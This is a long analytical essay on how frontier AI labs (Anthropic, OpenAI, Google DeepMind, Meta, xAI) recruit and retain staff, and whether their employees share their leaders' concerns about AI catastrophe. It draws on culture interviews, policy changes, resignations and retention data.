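Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has held a culture interview "since day one". Two former employees told Axios that the stock question was not part of it in their time, but posts on Blind suggest that interviewers were using it by 2025. Anthropic may have added the question after they left. According to Observer, the company's valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $350 billion between March and November 2025, which gave it a new reason to ask about money.

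Some candidates prepare with private coaches or with engineers from leading AI companies who run mock interviews. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that some pay more than $4,000. Aline Lerner, founder of one such coaching company, told Bloomberg that the expense makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000.

### What the interview filters

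Candidates have not described being asked for their p(doom). The question about shares tests what a person would give up, and people can accept the loss for different reasons. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may accept it easily, since the shares would be worthless in that case anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may also accept it, because they trust Anthropic's judgement or don't care much about money. The interview probably turns away people who think talk of catastrophe is silly, at least if Huxiu is right about how answers are marked. It would be much worse at separating a p(doom) of 5% from one of 40%.

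Applicants at the other extreme could answer the stock question best. A person with a p(doom) of 90% might truthfully say she would be relieved if Anthropic gave up. The interviewer would then presumably ask why she wanted to help build frontier models. Many people with her views have no good answer to that and never apply.

Candidates also give up no money by answering that they wouldn't mind losing it, and those who have read Blind know which answer to avoid. The low pay that OpenAI's first recruits accepted was better evidence of motive. Fixed offers provide a little evidence of this kind, since they put off people who expect to bargain, but accepting one is only a modest sacrifice at Anthropic's level of pay.

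An example with invented figures shows how much rehearsal could matter. The earlier pool has 600 applicants, of whom 200 are worried, and in this example the culture interview is the only hurdle. At first, 80% of the worried applicants and 40% of the others pass. Then half of those who would have failed in each group learn to give the right answers.

| Rehearsal | Worried who pass | Others who pass | Hiring ratio | Worried share of those who pass |
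|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 50% |
| Half of those who would fail | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 39% |
| Everyone who would fail | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 33% |

With enough coaching, the proportion of worried people among candidates who pass is the same as among applicants. The moral-quandary question may filter better than the hypothetical about shares, because follow-up questions about a candidate's own past are harder to rehearse, although a skilled liar can prepare for that question too.

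The interview may also affect who applies. Now that the press has reported the stock question, someone who finds it sanctimonious can apply elsewhere, and someone who likes it may be more inclined to apply. Anthropic's careers page also emphasizes the mission, using the word six times in its outline of the interview process. This self-selection does not depend on the interviewers' skill, though it is weaker among applicants who mostly want the money and are willing to act the part.

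If the ordinary employees who run the interview favour candidates who reason as they do, the staff will grow more alike, which is what Schneider warned about. Huxiu reports that candidates get extra marks for well-argued criticism, which would work against this if true. But interviewers are most likely to find a criticism well argued when it starts from premises they share, such as that the danger from AI is real.

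### From 85 employees to 5,300

The documents Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026 include its headcount. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* gives the two most recent figures in the table, and Pasricha gives the two earlier ones.

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 |
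| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 |

The last figure is close to the LinkedIn count Trask used to calculate his signature rates, so his rate for Anthropic was about right. It is also roughly double the 2,500 that news reports still gave that summer.

Even if nobody had left, the people who worked there in late 2023 would make up under 6% of the staff, and those from the end of 2024 about 18%, so the frightened employees Roose described are now a small minority. Suppose that 80% of the 940 people there at the end of 2024 were worried and that all 940 stayed. If half of the newcomers were worried, as in the example without rehearsal, the overall share would now be 55%. If 39% were, as in the middle row, it would be 46%. As at OpenAI, the share now depends mostly on who has joined since.

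Growth could also weaken the filter itself. Anthropic's headcount grew by an average of just over 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If it held three culture interviews for each person it added, employees would be conducting more than 600 a month, and many of the interviewers would be recent hires. Growth might have been even faster without Claude. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company told investors Claude lets its teams do work that would traditionally have needed larger ones.

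The new jobs differ from the old ones too. In August 2026 Fore counted more than 500 vacancies, including about 90 in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. For job roles alone to explain Anthropic's lead in signatures in July, safety researchers would have to make up at least a quarter of the staff. That is unlikely if all of AI research and engineering is only an eighth of the openings, although vacancies show where a company is growing rather than its current makeup.

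Anthropic has hired some senior executives from ordinary technology companies. Observer lists a chief technology officer from Stripe, a security chief from Netflix and a chief product officer who co-founded Instagram, alongside the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The first three's previous jobs don't show how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. But they did not come up through effective altruism or a safety fellowship, so Anthropic can't assume that they arrived with the founders' beliefs.

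Many applicants may simply want to work for a successful company. Heather Doshay of the investment firm SignalFire told Mint in 2025 that the mission was a huge draw, and that candidates named Anthropic as their dream employer more often than any other company. Michael Shamos, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought such preferences followed the technology, so that people want to work for Anthropic when everyone admires Claude. If he is right, applying to Anthropic is the weakest evidence of a person's views on risk in the years when the company attracts applicants most easily.

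Amodei reportedly shares some of this worry. A source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. In public he has been more positive, saying on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had done an "extraordinarily good job" of holding together and that everyone there had faith in the others' motives. By the end of June, the staff's options were worth $98.2 billion on paper, which gave people with no interest in the mission a strong financial reason to pretend they had one.

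Amodei does not rely on hiring alone. In the same interview, he said that he spent a third or more of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). Every two weeks he speaks to the whole staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document, and he answers employees' questions in writing during the week. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that his essays, memos and talks have given the staff a common set of beliefs. If this influence works, a survey could find newcomers as worried about AI risk as the founders, even though many were not when they passed the culture interview.

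Since the listing, Amodei has tried to use recruits to put pressure on competitors. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that he asks new hires to explain their decision to the companies they turned down, and that he expects a rival to get "really sick of it" after hearing it five times. If new hires cite safety, rivals have a motive to take safety more seriously. New hires who do this have also stated their reason for choosing Anthropic aloud to someone else, and people tend to become attached to reasons they have given in public.

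### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until 2026, applicants worried about AI risk could point to a written promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Anthropic had promised to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. 80,000 Hours cited the policy as a reason a responsible lab might do good, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind seemed to have followed Anthropic's example with their own policies.

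In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company blamed competitive pressure and the lack of regulation, and that critics saw a move away from its founders' safety-first identity. The company's reasons are consistent with the founding argument, since a careful lab that falls behind can no longer set an example, but any lab could give the same reasons at any time.

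The rewrite gives recruits less reason to believe that joining helps, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Applicants who could once rely on a rule now have to trust the people who run the company, so those who are worried about AI but sceptical of management have less reason to apply or to stay. Anthropic has not published how many people left over the change. In July, five months later, its staff still had the highest signature rate of the three labs compared, so a mass exit of worried employees is very unlikely.

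In the culture interview, Anthropic was asking candidates to accept the loss of their shares if it stopped for safety's sake, while it was withdrawing its promise to stop under defined conditions. Anthropic can point to other sacrifices. Axios notes that the company lost government contracts after it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and that it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. But Claude then became the most downloaded app in American app stores, and Axios could not establish that either decision cost the company money overall.

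Anthropic's prospectus for investors differs in tone from its pitch to recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi whose account of the July statement appears above, discusses the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The filing does cover risk, though. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors, including the possibility that AI systems could threaten humanity's existence. Lawyers insist on such lists, so they are poor evidence of what anyone at the company believes.

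With the pledge gone, more depends on the views of the people at Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust will elect most of the board, the founders will jointly hold just over half the votes on most other matters, and employees will receive shares that carry votes on a few limited questions. Mowshowitz reads the documents as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, hiring choices made through the culture interview could one day determine who controls the company.

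### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) judged that even the departures of Geoffrey Hinton from Google and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI had not had quite the same effect.

Coxon is one of the few people who have worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and can compare them from inside. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understand the risk well but are caught in a race because they believe no competitor would be as responsible as they are. His description fits the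 difference in signature rates, but it is one man's impression of two large companies, and he had worked in only part of each.

He criticized the belief that Anthropic's work reduces the danger, but did not accuse his colleagues of taking the risk lightly. Two of them publicly agreed with him about the risk and stayed at the company. Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him adding that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

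Coxon and the two who stayed all take the danger seriously, but only Coxon lost confidence in the company, as Leike did at OpenAI.

Nolan recalls that the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" covers only the next ten years, so he is more worried than that typical researcher, though perhaps not by as much as the headlines suggested. He is also a safety researcher, so his view is a poor guide to what the rest of Anthropic's staff think.

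Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was describing AI developers as a whole and gave no count. If he is right, that is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that pay makes people complacent, because senior staff usually own the most stock.

Growth could explain the pattern without anyone changing their mind. Anthropic's senior people are often its earliest employees, who came largely from circles that already feared AI, while later recruits may be less worried on average. But senior people also see more of what unreleased models do and have had longer to think about it, which could have raised their p(doom) after they joined. A company might also promote people who share its leaders' concerns. Anthropic could test the first explanation by comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year.

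Coxon ended by urging other lab researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions. The appeal is likely to influence only those who are already worried, and Anthropic probably employs the most of them, so it could lose the most researchers.

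## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: other pitches and whom they drew

OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's founding story both presented the danger of AI as a reason to join. Google DeepMind has recruited mostly on scientific discovery, Meta on open models and xAI on building an AI that seeks the truth. Founders of DeepMind and xAI nevertheless warned that AI could end humanity, so these two labs give some idea of whether employees share a leader's fears when the recruiting pitch leaves them out.

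### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google DeepMind now describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its best-known results are scientific, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two Google DeepMind staff shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. A biologist could join to do this kind of research without having a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

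Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was thinking about the danger of advanced AI before the company existed. He defended his doctoral thesis in Lugano in June 2008, according to a notice from his university, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Most of the thesis concerns a mathematical model of an ideal AI, but he ended by arguing that a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He also told Despres, in *Interview with Shane Legg*, that the safety of advanced AI was among his interests. The interview apparently predates DeepMind, since he was studying financial markets at the time.

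Legg's starkest remarks date from 2011, the year after he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He told the forum LessWrong that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century", as NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* recounts, and that human extinction would probably occur eventually, with technology playing a part. The press repeated that line for years, but by "eventually" Legg meant anything up to a million years. He said the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

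When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for roughly $500 million, it agreed to create a board to review AI safety and ethics. The founders' concern about safety was therefore written into the contract, which makes it harder to dismiss as talk.

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he would often talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it might pose, to "see how they react to it". Many people found the subject "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking well beyond the current technology. This screens out people who find AGI absurd, but an applicant who was excited about AGI arriving soon could pass as easily as one who was frightened. Legg himself gave a 70% chance that researchers would know by 2028 how to make powerful AI behave as intended, and said the problem might turn out to be easier than people think.

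If the pattern O'Donovan and colleagues found among believers in AGI also holds for applicants, such a filter could still indirectly raise both the share of staff who are worried and the share who want to move fast.

Legg's conversations may have changed minds too. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him led her to worry about her children's future. If someone has a conversation like that before accepting an offer, a survey of staff on their first day would record the new worry as a prior belief, even though the lab had influenced it.

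In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group it had started in 2011. Brain had no founding mission to build AGI, and its researchers had come for large computers, the freedom to publish and the chance to improve products such as Google Translate. Some of them still worried about catastrophe. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked there when they helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of research questions. Geoffrey Hinton, who had also worked at Brain, resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

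A merger can change a lab's average belief about AI risk even if nobody applies, leaves or changes their mind. If 40% of one group and 20% of another group the same size are worried, 30% of the combined lab is worried. Nobody has published such figures for DeepMind and Brain. The closest figure is the membership of Legg's internal "AGI community", which had about 600 people after the merger, or a quarter of the staff. He described them as passionate about AGI, which doesn't mean they feared it, and the other three-quarters may simply not join discussion groups. Still, a low share is what one would expect after a company founded to build AGI took in many people hired for other reasons.

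### Meta

Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024) that releasing models for anyone to download and modify would spread the benefits, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and make AI safer because more people could inspect it. Meta's research lab, FAIR, had made a similar pitch to recruits since 2013, when Yann LeCun became its first director, promising that they could publish their work and pursue long-term questions.

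OpenAI had made a similar offer in 2015, and Sutskever's private worry that openness would help unscrupulous developers applies to Meta too, since nobody can withdraw a model that others have already copied. People who share that worry have a reason to avoid Meta, but those who most fear a few companies controlling AI have a reason to join it. Both groups could call themselves very worried about AI, so asking only how worried they are would not distinguish them.

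LeCun gave safety-minded researchers another reason to look elsewhere. He told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", and he often repeated the point. He argued that language models cannot plan or understand the physical world, so human-level AI needs new ideas. He also thought the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so an intelligent machine would not develop it by accident. He expected engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did jet engines. Critics answer that an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because more control would help it reach almost any goal.

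Yann LeCun was the public face of Meta's research for more than a decade, although he gave up running FAIR in 2018 to become chief AI scientist and did not manage the team that built Meta's later products. A researcher who thought concerns about AI risk were silly would have felt at home there. 80,000 Hours steered worried applicants elsewhere by favouring labs that acknowledged the danger. LeCun's prominence and this advice probably both lowered Meta's application ratio for worried people, though nobody has measured by how much.

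FAIR's original pitch had not relied on claims about superintelligence, but Zuckerberg changed the pitch in 2025. He set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some with enormous pay offers. In a public letter that July, he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version of it. He also conceded that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

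Meta's senior staff changed too. Joelle Pineau, who had run FAIR, left in spring 2025, and LeCun left at the end of the year to start a company built on a different approach to AI. Wang had recently co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats superintelligence as a threat to national security and proposes that states deter one another from racing to control it. Shengjia Zhao, the new chief scientist, later signed the 2026 statement on pacing AI. Meta's scientific leadership became more concerned about advanced AI mainly because new people replaced the old ones, since LeCun had not changed his mind.

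The rest of the company did not necessarily follow. The engineers Zuckerberg hired in 2025 had many reasons to accept, including the money and the computing power, so their decision to join is weak evidence of their views on risk.

### xAI

At the launch of xAI in July 2023, Elon Musk said its purpose was to understand the universe, and he presented this as a safety plan. According to Fox Business' *Musk tells Twitter users xAI will aim to solve mysteries*, he thought the safest AI to build was a curious one that seeks the truth. In remarks quoted by Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI*, he reasoned that a curious AI would favour humanity because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without. The argument is weak, because an AI that finds people interesting can still harm them, as biologists sometimes harm the mice they study.

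Musk also said at the launch that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic (quoted in Tesmanian). Startups Magazine reported that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was advising the company. xAI's founding story was thus quite like Anthropic's, in that AI is dangerous, others will build it anyway, and the company would build it more safely. Musk still describes AI as dangerous, and in April 2026 he reportedly told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that it "could kill us all" (Roytburg (2026)). Under questioning, he accepted that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk and that this applies to xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

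In 2023 Musk presented truth-seeking as a safety proposal, but prospective engineers have mostly heard a different pitch. In May 2024 he invited people to join xAI "if you believe in our mission", which he said required pursuing truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness". Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers*, interpreted this as a political signal, since Musk thought rival chatbots had a left-wing bias.

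xAI also asks job applicants to believe in its mission. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) lists "You believe truth-seeking AI is the most important and challenging problem" among the basic qualifications. *Technical Recruiter* (2026) states a preference for people who genuinely share the mission, and recruiters help decide who else is hired. Read literally, the requirement for technical staff would exclude someone who thinks preventing extinction is the most important problem, unless she accepts Musk's argument that truth-seeking AI prevents it. But the interview steps xAI lists are almost all technical, so applicants probably don't have to show that they hold this belief.

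Other adverts do not require applicants to hold any view of AI. In its advert for an *Exceptional Software Engineer (London)*, xAI asked for a history of remarkable achievement and encouraged people with no background in machine learning to apply. Its careers page offers ambitious goals, fast execution and competitive pay.

xAI has advertised for people worried about risk too, at least in safety jobs. A 2025 advert for alignment engineers included work on deception and power-seeking in Grok, its chatbot, and xAI asked each applicant to name the most urgent problem in AI safety. In xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, the company mentions "minimizing existential risks", although the duties it lists mostly concern content that breaks its rules. The alignment question is the closest parallel to Anthropic's interview, but Anthropic puts its questions to everyone, including sales staff.

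### What happened to safety staff at xAI

Devin Kim was an early member of the team that refined Grok after its initial training. He had worked on safety projects at Scale AI, so his interest in safety predated xAI. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, alleging that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and his supervisor, had dismissed him in September 2025 just before he was due to present safety findings to the leadership. The complaint, as described in *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026), does not blame Musk. Kim says Musk had told the company to follow the law and test its models properly. He accuses Ba of ignoring those instructions and of once telling him that "AI will kill us all anyway".

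No court has tested these claims, and Kim is seeking damages. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to reporters. When Kim left, he posted a cheerful message about the systems his team had built to speed up Grok's development, so anyone classifying departures from public posts alone would have concluded that he left satisfied. The Center for AI Safety, whose director had advised xAI at its launch, made him its president shortly before he sued.

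If Ba did make the remark and meant it, he would count as "worried" in any survey that asked for p(doom), but Kim's lawyers portray him as driven to make xAI the first to reach superintelligence. A high p(doom) does not make someone cautious if they think the outcome is fixed.

Other former employees described a wider problem. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This seems to conflict with Kim's account of Musk's instructions. Both accounts could be right if Musk objected to limits on what Grok may say but wanted the tests that the law requires. But the former employees were anonymous, and Kim has a legal interest in separating Ba's conduct from company policy.

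Ba left in February 2026. By late March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left (The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026)). Musk said that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it. He attributed some exits to a reorganisation intended to increase speed.

The departing staff gave varied reasons. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* reports that Vahid Kazemi wrote that all the labs were building the same thing and that it was boring. Another left to start something that would accelerate science, and a third founded an AI infrastructure company. Two unnamed former employees complained about safety. Because all the co-founders left, whatever they believed, their exits can't show whether beliefs affected which co-founders stayed. Across the whole company, Kim's case would count as the loss of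 a worried employee and Ba's as the loss of an alleged opponent of safety work.

### Accelerationism

Commentators sometimes treat Meta and xAI as the accelerationist labs, in contrast to Anthropic. The term comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began on Twitter in 2022 and whose name plays on effective altruism. In December 2023, Forbes identified its best-known advocate, who wrote as "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. He and his allies argue that life and markets are natural processes for capturing and using energy, that intelligence extends them, and that people should help civilisation climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. They see attempts to slow AI as futile and as a way for a few institutions to take control. Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that this tendency to capture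 and use more energy is good, or that people would survive it.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a simpler case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He argued that technology has solved most of the problems people have given it and that AI will save lives, so delaying it causes preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. He listed existential risk among the ideas he opposed and Beff Jezos among his movement's patron saints.

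His argument about deaths depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a year's delay costs a million lives that AI would have saved. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points

Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% and thinks a year's delay for extra safety work would remove even a hundredth of that risk should choose the delay. Andreessen can reply that the risk is close to zero, or that delay doesn't reduce it, for example because less careful countries would carry on. An accelerationist therefore needs to hold one of those beliefs, not just like technology.

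Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and his firm was among the investors that put $6 billion into xAI in 2024, as Hetzner reported. But the same firm backed Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI and which pitches itself entirely on safety. An investor's opinions are weak evidence of what a lab believes, and weaker still for its engineers.

The lab leaders only partly fit the definition. Musk told xAI staff in February 2026 that "What matters is velocity and acceleration", explaining that whoever moves faster will lead (Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026)). Someone terrified of AI could want to race for the same reason. LeCun thought the fears were overstated but doubted that the industry was on the path to human-level AI. Zuckerberg comes closest, since he has called preaching doom the more dangerous course, though he has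 also written that superintelligence carries risks.

Ba's farewell message resembles e/acc more closely. He described xAI's mission as advancing humanity on the Kardashev scale and expected AI systems that improve themselves within a year, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). Engineers and science-fiction readers used the scale for decades before e/acc existed, so the phrase is at most a hint. Google's co-founder Larry Page is another possible example. Musk has long said that Page called him a "specieist" for putting people ahead of future machines. But Musk is a rival with a grievance, and his story concerns Page's opinions, not DeepMind's hiring.

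None of the xAI adverts described above mentions accelerationism or asks applicants to believe that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated. SpaceXSI's *Exceptional Software Engineer*, the version that followed the merger with SpaceX, pitches superintelligence that will help humanity understand the universe and keeps the line about truth-seeking. The departing engineers' posts are about boredom, science and start-ups, and wanting to accelerate science does not by itself make an engineer an accelerationist.

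"Accelerationist lab" is therefore mostly an outsiders' label. People use it to describe how fast a company moves, then apply it to the staff. Self-described accelerationists very probably work at several labs, and some may have chosen xAI or Meta because of those views, but neither xAI's pitch nor Zuckerberg's letters select for them directly.

If the OpenAI employee quoted earlier is right about his colleagues, most recruits without strong fears probably aren't strongly enthusiastic about speed either. Accelerationists and indifferent engineers would give similar answers to many survey questions, and both would have ignored the July statement. The two groups would probably behave differently if their lab slowed down for safety.

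| Recruit | View of catastrophe | Main reason for joining | If the lab slowed down for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Overstated, or worth risking | To speed AI up | Would object, and might move to a faster lab |
| AGI sceptic | Too remote to matter | The science, or open publication | Would think it pointless but could stay |
| Indifferent | No settled view | Pay, computing power, colleagues | Would stay while the job remained good |
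| Fatalist | Likely and unavoidable | To take part, or to be first | Would see no use in it |

A reckless reputation can leave a lab with few worried staff, mainly by keeping worried people away, without attracting many accelerationists. In an invented pool of 1,000 engineers, 200 are worried, 30 are accelerationists and 770 are neither. A lab with a reckless reputation draws applications from 5% of the worried (10 people), 30% of the accelerationists (9) and 10% of the rest (77). Worried people make up about 10% of the applicants, half their share of the pool, and accelerationists make up 9%, triple their share, but 80% of the applicants are neither.

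The mix affects how staff respond if the leadership changes its mind. If opinions about AI follow the same pattern as party politics in the American voting study, indifferent engineers would be the easiest to persuade when a company like Meta appoints more cautious scientists, while committed accelerationists would be more likely to argue or leave.

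## Pay, retention and moves between labs

When an engineer moves to another lab, or refuses to, her choice gives some evidence of what she values. If staff choose labs based on their beliefs about AI risk, worried people should gather and stay at the labs they trust, whereas if they choose based on money, they should go wherever they expect to earn most. Several firms have counted who stays and who moves, but none asked them what they believed.

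### Who stays

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data. Among employees each company had hired at least two years earlier, the share still there at the end of their second year was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described Anthropic's 80% retention rate as applying to people hired "over the last two years", but most of those people could not yet have completed two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the hiring dates as 2021 to early 2023. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its rate is probably based on little more than a hundred people, and chance could easily move it by four points either way. Anthropic's two-point lead over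 DeepMind could therefore easily be due to chance, though its 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to explain that way.

SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always keep up to date. It left out xAI because it was too new. It counted Meta as a whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page, so the 64% figure is very weak evidence about AI researchers.

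SignalFire also has interests of its own. It manages about $3 billion, invests in AI start-ups and promotes its data as a reason for founders to work with it. Two months after the report, it published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an admiring article written with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting. Nothing suggests that SignalFire adjusted its figures in Anthropic's favour.

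The two publications also explain the 80% differently. The report attributes it to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, career paths that don't force people into management, and engineers' liking for Claude, and does not mention AI risk. The article attributes it to the mission, and adds that 88% of candidates for technical jobs accepted Anthropic's offers, compared with 95% for sales and similar jobs. If concern about AI were the main draw, one might expect technical candidates to accept more often. More probably, the gap arose because sales candidates had fewer rival offers.

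DeepMind kept almost the same share of its staff with a pitch about science. Its contracts may be part of the reason. Nolan reports that DeepMind was said to be enforcing clauses that barred some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months, on full pay. Labs can therefore have similar retention rates for different reasons, which need not include beliefs about risk.

### Who moves where

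SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* gives the same figures as numbers of people. Anthropic gained 8.2 people from OpenAI for each one it lost to OpenAI, and 10.6 from DeepMind for each one it lost to DeepMind.

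These counts overstate the difference in preference, because a bigger company has more people who can leave. Around the end of 2024, OpenAI had roughly 1,700 staff and Anthropic 940, and DeepMind had about 2,400 after its merger with Google Brain. Adjusted for size, an OpenAI or DeepMind employee was still a little over four times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to move the other way. This estimate is rough because the head counts include people who are not engineers.

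SignalFire has not updated these numbers, and its follow-up, SignalFire (2026), gives no retention rates for the labs or figures for moves between them. The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

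| Lab | People hired for each who left | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

The middle column depends on hiring as well as retention, so a lab that hires quickly will score well even if its staff leave as often as anyone else's. Anthropic's growth of 152% would turn 100 researchers into 252. With 22 arrivals per departure, about 159 people must join and seven must leave. Those seven are roughly 4% of the average number on staff during the year. The same calculation gives 14% for OpenAI. If Anthropic's researchers had left at OpenAI's rate, its ratio would still have been about 7 to 1, purely because it was growing faster. The rest of its lead reflects people staying, although the calculation combines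 growth since 2022 with departures in 2025.

Another set of ratios fails this check. According to Tech Today's article *SignalFire*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the investor's 2025 data, Anthropic hired only 2.68 engineers for each one it lost. At Anthropic's rate of growth, that would mean more than half its engineers left every year, which contradicts SignalFire's own 80% retention figure. The two figures must measure different things. SignalFire acknowledged, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young to judge their retention reliably.

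Zeki also found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta make nearly opposite pitches about AI risk but drew similar numbers from DeepMind. Leavers' views on risk may have decided which of the two they joined, with the worried going to Anthropic and the unworried to Meta, or those views may have played no part.

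The reasons people gave support the second reading. Five current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Others missed the freedom to publish and to follow open-ended research. Nolan reports no one citing fear of catastrophe. People leaving for Anthropic might not volunteer to a reporter that they thought their old employer was reckless, but researchers who resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024 were willing to say so.

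### Meta's offers as a test

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began personally contacting researchers to recruit them for Meta's new superintelligence unit. His offers came close to an experiment because people at several labs were offered very large sums within a few weeks, and anyone who refused gave up real money rather than just telling an interviewer they would be willing to.

The size of the offers is disputed. Sam Altman claimed that Meta was promising OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. 이's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* reports that people at Meta called this exaggerated and that Lucas Beyer, who moved there from OpenAI, denied receiving such a bonus. But Meta reportedly offered more than $200 million over several years to Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's team for building large AI models.

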